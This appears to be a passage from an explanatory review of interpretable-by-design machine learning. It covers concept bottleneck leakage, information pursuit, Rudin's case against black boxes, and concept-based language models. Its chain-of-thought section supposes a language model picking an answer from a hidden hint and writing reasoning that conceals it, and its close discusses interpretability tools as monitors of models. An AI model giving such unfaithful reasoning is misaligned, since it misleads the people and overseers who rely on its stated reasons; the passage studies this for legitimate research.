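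Leakage gets worse when the concept set lacks something the label depends on. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label depended on three concepts, but the CBM had only two of them. It still predicted the label almost perfectly, because its scores for those two concepts also carried information about the third. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) also identify an insufficient concept set as a cause of leakage, and report that leakage harms both the accuracy of the concepts and the user's ability to correct them.

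*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) goes further and concludes that the concepts in a CBM don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. But its evidence comes from post-hoc explanations, so it is weaker than the experiment with digits for anyone who shares Vidal's doubts about those methods.

Yes-or-no answers prevent leakage in the simplest cases. In the digit example, both answers would always be no, and accuracy would fall to chance. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) confirms this on other datasets whose concepts reveal nothing about the label. Models that used scores were highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 50% when the scores were converted to yes-or-no answers.

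With many concepts, however, yes-or-no answers can together help predict the label even if the concepts mean nothing to a person. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and treated the side on which an image fell as a concept. One such answer predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 56% accuracy, and 100 answers reached 78%. Using the corresponding scores instead of yes-or-no answers raised accuracy to 92%.

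IP's short chains of yes-or-no answers further limit the room for hidden information. Five answers can sort images into at most 32 groups, but a chain of 50 leaves far more room. The answers can also carry information about the label if the network that produces them has recognised the class first, as may happen with the bird attributes.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake because real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must get information elsewhere or make many errors.

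Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on CUB with only 22 concepts. One CBM learned its two parts separately and had little leakage. The other, leaky model had 500 extra unnamed units that could carry any useful information. Its training also penalised wrong labels when the named concepts were set to their true values, so that it would respond to corrections. The leaky model identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the other, though their concept scores were about equally accurate. Corrections still improved the leaky model's predictions. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for a species were the same in both models.

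These results show that some models with leakage can still be corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage is much less accurate and explains no more than one with leakage.

For Vidal's purposes, though, the leaky model loses the main benefit. The 500 unnamed units could respond to a mark left by the scanner, and a doctor reading the named concepts couldn't tell. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. Vidal's approach is to make the query set sufficient, so the model needs no unnamed information. This is feasible only if someone can write thousands of suitable queries and answer them for every image.

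### Queries written by a language model

Chattopadhyay and colleagues automated both steps in a 2024 paper. They took their queries from lists of concepts that other researchers had compiled for CBMs by asking GPT, OpenAI's language model, for the important features of each class. Each concept becomes a question about whether it is present in the image. This produces 4,523 queries for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

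Earlier concept-based models relied on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to answer queries. CLIP turns an image and a phrase into vectors, and the similarity between them, a number on a continuous scale, indicates how well they match. In one example, V-IP's first query, about an "ingredients label", got the answer −1.35, which a user can't interpret. V-IP's next query was about shrimp, even though its most likely classes at that point were bison, bighorn sheep and camels.

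Chattopadhyay and colleagues consider a chain of answers readable if the user can look at any other image and tell whether it would produce the same answers. People can do this for "mammal: yes", but nobody can tell which images would score −1.35 for an ingredients label. Counting positive scores as yes and negative ones as no makes the answers readable but often wrong.

Their solution is a small network called Concept-QA, which takes CLIP's vectors for the image and the concept and outputs yes or no. To create training labels without human annotators, they ask GPT whether each concept matters for recognising each class. If GPT's answer is no for "a garment" and tigers, every tiger photograph is labelled no for that concept. Otherwise, the label is a probability based on CLIP's similarity score.

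To check the answers, the team labelled image-concept pairs by hand. The table compares Concept-QA with the better of two ways of turning CLIP scores into yes-or-no answers. The last three columns give results for V-IP using Concept-QA's answers.

| Dataset | Correct answers, Concept-QA | Correct answers, CLIP | Queries available | Average queries asked | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
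| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 80% | 66% | 128 | 5.5 | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 80% | 54% | 824 | 21.3 | 77.3% |
| CUB (birds) | 80% | 56% | 208 | 24.7 | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | 87% | 55% | 4,523 | 49.6 | 68.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 83% | 58% | 2,207 | 32.1 | 46.5% |

Concept-QA is clearly better than CLIP alone. It also takes only 0.04 seconds per answer, compared with 1.52 for BLIP2, a much larger model that answers questions about images. But its accuracy percentages overstate how well it recognises concepts, because most concepts are absent from most images, so "no" is usually the right answer. One version of BLIP2 got 86% of the answers right on CIFAR-100 while recognising almost none of the concepts that were present. Concept-QA's F1 score, which ignores correct "no" answers, is between 0.38 and 0.62 out of 1.

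Even at 80% to 87% accuracy, a chain of 20 or 50 answers will usually contain several errors. In one of the paper's examples, Concept-QA wrongly answers that a great white shark does not live near water. V-IP then selects a series of questions about snakes. It recovers after selecting a question about whether this is a marine animal, and eventually predicts the right species. The explanation for this correct label still includes the false answer and the snake questions it led to.

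Concept-QA's training labels raise the same concern as the majority vote on CUB. They depend heavily on the class, so Concept-QA can do well by first recognising a tiger and then answering as GPT would about tigers. The bird queries include "fast, erratic flight patterns", which a photograph can't show, so a network can answer this only by guessing from the kind of bird it sees.

### Learned queries and sparse codes

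In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected to models that learn their own concepts, because these may not match the user's. Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, including Vidal, nevertheless learn the query set from data in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit* (2025). Learning may find useful queries that experts and GPT would miss. But training selects queries for their predictive value, so they may not mean what their wording suggests. The 2022 objection applies until someone checks this with users.

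A second line of work replaces questions with *sparse coding*, which describes an image as a combination of a few concepts. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal introduced this version, IP-OMP, in 2023. As Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe it in the tutorial, CLIP turns the image into a vector x and each concept into a column of a matrix D. The method then looks for coefficients β that

minimise the number of non-zero entries in β, subject to Dβ = x,

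allowing for some noise. It proceeds greedily, like IP. At each step it picks the concept most closely aligned with the part of x that the earlier concepts leave unexplained. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the coefficients, and the explanation consists of the coefficients and the classifier's weights.

IP-OMP is close to what Vidal criticises in CBMs. Its last step is linear, and the user has to read weights. The coefficients are also continuous, so they are about as hard to interpret as CLIP's −1.35, and they can leak information. IP-OMP also selects concepts using the image vector itself, so the choice of concepts can carry information about the image, which V-IP prevents. However, the method is simple and needs no annotated answers.

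### The right label with the wrong concepts

In their 2026 paper, Nguyen and colleagues point out another weakness of sparse coding. Sparse coding may classify a photograph of a cat correctly while listing "vehicle" among the concepts. Such an explanation can be faithful if the classifier used that coefficient, but it is incorrect.

Their remedy, Hierarchical Concept Embedding and Pursuit (HCEP), arranges the concepts in a tree. A valid explanation has to follow one path from the root to a class, such as animal, mammal, cat. For each class, HCEP averages the CLIP vectors of its training images, and for each broader category it averages the vectors of the categories below. It then represents every step down the tree by the difference between the two vectors, so that

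cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

The difference between "polar bear" and "bear", for example, should correspond to something like white fur. Without this construction, the shortest description of a cat would be "cat".

HCEP searches the hierarchy from the top and considers only the categories directly below the current one. Once it has chosen "animal", it can no longer add "vehicle". Because an early mistake would make the rest of the path wrong, it keeps several candidate paths and chooses the one that best reconstructs the image vector.

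Nguyen and colleagues tested HCEP on CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured how many of the selected concepts lay on the correct path through the concept tree, and how much of that path the method found. HCEP did better on both measures than ordinary sparse coding and a CBM, with similar classification accuracy. With only 25 training images per class on ImageNet, it was also more accurate than the other interpretable methods. These results depend on a good tree, and the team acknowledges that a poor one can produce wrong explanations. ImageNet comes with WordNet, a curated hierarchy of English words, but for CIFAR-100 the team had a language model generate the tree.

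The tree rules out absurd combinations, but it also changes what counts as a correct explanation. The score compares the selected concepts with the class's position in the tree, without checking what is visible in the photograph. Unless the tree has several routes to "cat", every photograph of a cat has the same correct explanation, and only the coefficients differ. Vidal makes the same objection to CBMs. The path also ends at the class, so it shows the user how the model narrowed its answer from animal to cat, but may not include the whiskers or ears that a person would point to.

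## Cynthia Rudin's argument, the cost in accuracy, and language models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against explaining black boxes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2019. In 2022, Chattopadhyay and colleagues cited it in support of their first premise, that post-hoc methods give little guarantee of faithfulness.

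Rudin argues that if an explanation agreed with the black box on every input, it could replace the black box. If it disagrees on some inputs, it misdescribes the model there. An explanation that agrees 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a defendant or patient cannot tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

This argument works best against explanations that make predictions themselves, such as LIME's simple model. A saliency map makes no predictions, so it couldn't replace the network. Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

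Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. She limits this claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and criminal records. On such data, she reports, complex models often perform no better than simple ones once the features are well prepared. A readable model also makes errors in the data easier to spot, and fixing them can raise accuracy.

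The main example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary system that Rudin describes as drawing on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found a model with three rules that was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest if the defendant

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
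- has more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Anyone can apply these rules by hand and dispute them in court.

Rudin gives a general reason to expect such models to exist. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and if that set is large, it probably includes a simple one. This isn't guaranteed, and someone still has to find the simple model.

The argument leads to a policy proposal. As *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises it, nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the survey, such a rule would almost entirely end the use of black boxes for these decisions. The proof is very hard to give, because failing to find a good interpretable model does not prove that none exists.

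### Where Rudin and Vidal differ

Rudin and Vidal both want models with built-in explanations for risky decisions, but they differ on which parts must be readable. Rudin favours models that a person can follow from start to finish, such as short rule lists and scoring systems in which a doctor adds up a few points. V-IP doesn't meet that standard because a neural network combines the answers. Vidal's group is stricter about the vocabulary used in explanations and wants the user to choose the terms.

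The difference shows in their views of *prototype networks*, which Rudin recommends for images. Such a network learns typical image parts from the training photographs, compares a new image with them and adds up the similarities. Its explanation for identifying a bird as a certain species can be that the bird's head resembles the head in a stored picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues object to prototypes for the same reason they object to learned concepts, and add that an explanation may involve a very large number of prototypes. A picture of a head also doesn't show the user whether its colour or its shape produced the match. But a prototype network needs no list of queries, so it is easier to build where experts haven't written one.

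### Two sources of lost accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth, while Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect a gap because interpretability is an extra constraint on learning. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give an inequality that helps to reconcile the two. Let X be the input, A the readable facts that a model extracts from it, and Ŷ the prediction it computes from those facts. Then

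I(Ŷ; Y) ≤ I(A; Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I(·; Y) is the information that each carries about the label Y. The step from X to A may lose information because the readable facts leave something out. The step from A to Ŷ may lose more because the model has to combine the facts in a simple way.

In a table of criminal records, the readable facts are the whole input, so only the second loss is possible, and Rudin claims it is usually small. Images and text also involve the first loss, which the recidivism example does not test. IP largely avoids the second loss because it lets a neural network combine the answers, although it can lose some accuracy by stopping early. However, the inequality concerns information, and a model trained on limited data may do better with fewer, well-chosen facts.

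The 2022 results allow separate estimates of the losses. The table compares IP with a neural network that receives the answers to all queries and with a strong black box that receives the whole input. The last column gives results for a standard decision tree built on the same queries.

| Task | IP | Black box, query answers only | Black box, whole input | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 76.73% | 76.30% | 82.70% | 68.80% |
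| News topics | 71.21% | 71.48% | 86.45% | 63.00% |
| Clothing | 85.60% | 88.43% | 96.70% | 80.80% |
| Japanese characters | 91.02% | 95.10% | 98.83% | 78.00% |
| Digits | 96.78% | 99.15% | 99.83% | 90.23% |

For birds and news, almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the query set. Restricting a black box to the query answers lowers its accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on birds and 15.0 on news, and IP does about as well as the restricted black box. The news queries cover only which words appear, not their order. The team had reduced the clothing images to black and white, which makes shirts hard to tell from pullovers. For digits, the query set lowers accuracy by only 0.7 points, and IP lowers it by another 2.4. For Japanese characters, the query set and IP each lower accuracy by about four points.

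These estimates are rough because the unrestricted black boxes are the best the team could find or train, and they differ from the restricted ones in more than their input. For news, the team used BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, so part of the 15 points may come from that training.

The decision trees count somewhat against Rudin. Bird attributes such as "yellow belly" are the kind of meaningful feature she has in mind, yet the tree scores 7.5 points below the neural network that uses the same answers. But the tree-building algorithm picks one split at a time, whereas Rudin recommends methods that search for the best simple model overall. Barbiero and colleagues argue more generally that a decision tree can represent any function only if it is allowed to grow too deep for a person to inspect. They also dispute the emphasis on sparsity, or using few features,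 which they consider useful in some fields but not essential to interpretability.

### Chest X-ray reports

Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025), including Vidal, tested IP on a medical task in *IP-CRR*. The model takes a radiologist's written report and predicts whether a given finding is present. To build the query set, the team extracted more than 590,000 short facts from over 220,000 reports, grouped similar ones, and kept 520. A language model, Flan-T5, then labels each fact as true, false or unknown for a given report, since the report may not mention the heart, for example.

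The comparison includes a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and CXR-BERT, a language model for chest X-ray reports whose layers were all trained further for the task. The scores are average precision, which is 1 if a model ranks every report with the finding above every report without it.

| Finding | IP | CBM | CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.972 | 0.947 | 0.984 |
| Support devices | 0.959 | 0.934 | 0.970 |
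| Pleural effusion | 0.925 | 0.874 | 0.962 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.892 | 0.791 | 0.964 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.578 | 0.345 | 0.992 |
| Pneumonia | 0.468 | 0.432 | 0.641 |

IP beats the CBM on all six findings. It also beats CXR-BERT on four of them when the team trains only that model's last layer. It comes close to the fully trained version on lung opacity and support devices, but fails badly on the calcified aorta.

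Ge and colleagues attribute the gap to CXR-BERT's more complex architecture and its earlier training, since IP's networks are small. Short chains can't be the reason, because these scores use all the queries. But the team doesn't report results for a black box that receives only the query answers, so the table doesn't show whether the gap comes from a weak classifier or from missing or wrong answers. Missing or wrong answers seem the more likely cause for the aorta, where the CBM does even worse. A radiologist usually states in words that the aorta is calcified, and a query set that omits this fact, or a model that answers the query about it badly, would lose most of the relevant information.

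If so, the result is not evidence that interpretability requires a large loss of accuracy. A rule that searches the report for a few phrases about calcification is easy to read and might be nearly as accurate as the black box, though Ge and colleagues did not test such a rule. Rudin's proposal would require a hospital to look for one before using CXR-BERT.

The chains are also long for a busy doctor. On lung opacity, IP needs about 30 queries to reach an average precision of nearly 0.95, and about 100 to reach 0.97.

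### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as *chain-of-thought*. This text looks like a built-in explanation because it uses the reader's own vocabulary and the model draws on it when producing its answer.

Nguyen and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that chain-of-thought is nevertheless not interpretable by design, because the answer depends on both the written reasoning and the original input. A model could choose its answer because of an irrelevant hint in the question, then write a plausible argument that never mentions the hint. V-IP's classifier receives only the query-answer chain, so its answer can't depend directly on the original input.

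Barbiero and colleagues tried to measure how much the second route matters. They asked the language model Qwen2.5 for answers with written reasoning, then compared how small changes in the input affected the answer and the reasoning. On their scale, 0 means that the answer's sensitivity lies entirely within the reasoning's sensitivity, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. The scores were consistently above 0.8. This suggests that much of what drives the answer bypasses the reasoning, but the test relies on gradients, so Vidal's doubts about gradient-based explanations also apply to it.

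Hiding the question before the model answers would prevent it from using the question directly. But the model that wrote the reasoning has seen the question, so its choice of words can still carry information that the reader doesn't notice, as concept scores do in a CBM.

### Asking questions with a language model

Vidal's group has instead adapted IP to language models. In *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*, which Vidal wrote with four coauthors, one model asks questions and another answers them. IP needs reliable probabilities, but language models are often far too confident or not confident enough. When two models played twenty questions, the estimated uncertainty barely fell as the answers came in, so it was little help in choosing the next question.

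The new version measures uncertainty by counting the labels that remain plausible. It keeps every label whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold τ:

C(chain) = { y : p̂(y | chain) > τ }.

The team sets the threshold τ on separate examples so that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A theorem from earlier work shows that the set's average size gives an upper limit on the entropy, so at each step the method picks the query expected to leave the smallest set. Strictly, the threshold should be right for each possible chain, but there are too many chains to check, so the team sets one threshold for each chain length.

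In a game with 20 animals and free-form questions and answers, the new version guessed correctly 83% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary IP. Both averaged between 10 and 11 questions. With yes-or-no answers, the new version reached only 37%, compared with 57% for a rival method that plans several questions ahead.

The team also used questions from US medical licensing exams, with one language model acting as the doctor and another as the patient. The new version was more accurate than ordinary IP in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about equal in neurology, where the team had only 36 cases for setting the threshold.

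A reader of these dialogues can see every fact about the patient that the doctor model received, but not how the model weighs them. The same is true of V-IP's classifier, but here the classifier is a general-purpose language model with billions of parameters. The medical test also weakens the guarantee because the team wrote a separate query set for each patient by turning the facts in the exam question into queries. A query about serum ferritin is available only if the exam question mentions ferritin, so its presence may hint at the diagnosis before anyone answers it. The model also writes a post-hoc explanation, a paragraph that summarises the dialogue and explains its decision.

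### Language models with built-in concepts

Other researchers build concepts into the language model itself. Nguyen and colleagues mention *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, as an example. Such a model passes its internal state through a layer of named concepts before producing its output.

Predicting from named concepts alone works poorly for writing text. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple children's stories, using 623 concepts. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of words that remain plausible at each step. When the models could predict only from the concepts, perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. This is to be expected, because knowing that a passage is about animals and friendship does not determine whether the next word is "a" or "the".

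Adding a *residual*, an extra channel for information that the concepts miss, closed most of the gap. In the team's preferred design, the residual cannot influence how the concept part learns, and a user can switch it off. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. But with the residual switched off, their model again performed about as badly as the concept-only model. Vidal's definition requires the prediction to depend on the concepts alone, and it no longer does when the residual is on.

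The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it splits the score of each possible next word into a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual.

The model has about 33,000 named concepts, which the company created by having software tag millions of documents and merging similar tags. It learns about 100,000 more concepts without names. Because the parts add up, a user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

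Steerling is also trained to fill in missing words, so an input with a word deleted resembles its training inputs. Andreas Madsen had earlier proposed this kind of training to make faithfulness measurable in models such as RoBERTa.

Guide Labs trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The evidence on scaling is less certain than the result for Steerling, because in the smallest models the concept layer is larger than the rest of the network and makes them perform unusually poorly, which exaggerates how fast the larger ones improve.

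The main limitation is that a person can read only part of the prediction. Named and unnamed concepts together make up about 88% of the contributions to a score, but this figure doesn't show how much comes from the named ones. The company considered removing the residual but kept it because the model became much less capable without it. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender. They claim only that certain questions about the model have reliable answers, not that people can understand all of it.

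Even Steerling's named concepts are too many to read. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depended mostly on about 500 of them. They could force it to use only 16, but it performed worse. For comparison, a chain of nine answers was enough for the flycatcher.

### Reading the internals of existing models

Most work on understanding language models starts with models that are already trained. *Mechanistic interpretability* studies a trained network's internal representations and computations to find out how they produce its behaviour. A widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks the network's internal activity into many features, some of which people can recognise and name. Mechanistic interpretability leaves the model's abilities intact, and researchers can apply it to the most capable systems, for which no interpretable-by-design version exists.

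Its explanations are post-hoc, however, and have some familiar problems. Madsen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features in the same network, and that autoencoders with random components do as well as fully trained ones on some tests. Barbiero and colleagues note that researchers may have to match features to human concepts again for every new version of a model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious safety failures.

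Even so, imperfect tools may be good enough for some safety work. Barez and colleagues discuss using them to monitor models and steer their behaviour, and an unreliable monitor can still be useful alongside other safeguards. Vidal and Rudin, however, are concerned with the person who has to act on a single prediction and usually has no other way to check the reason given for it.
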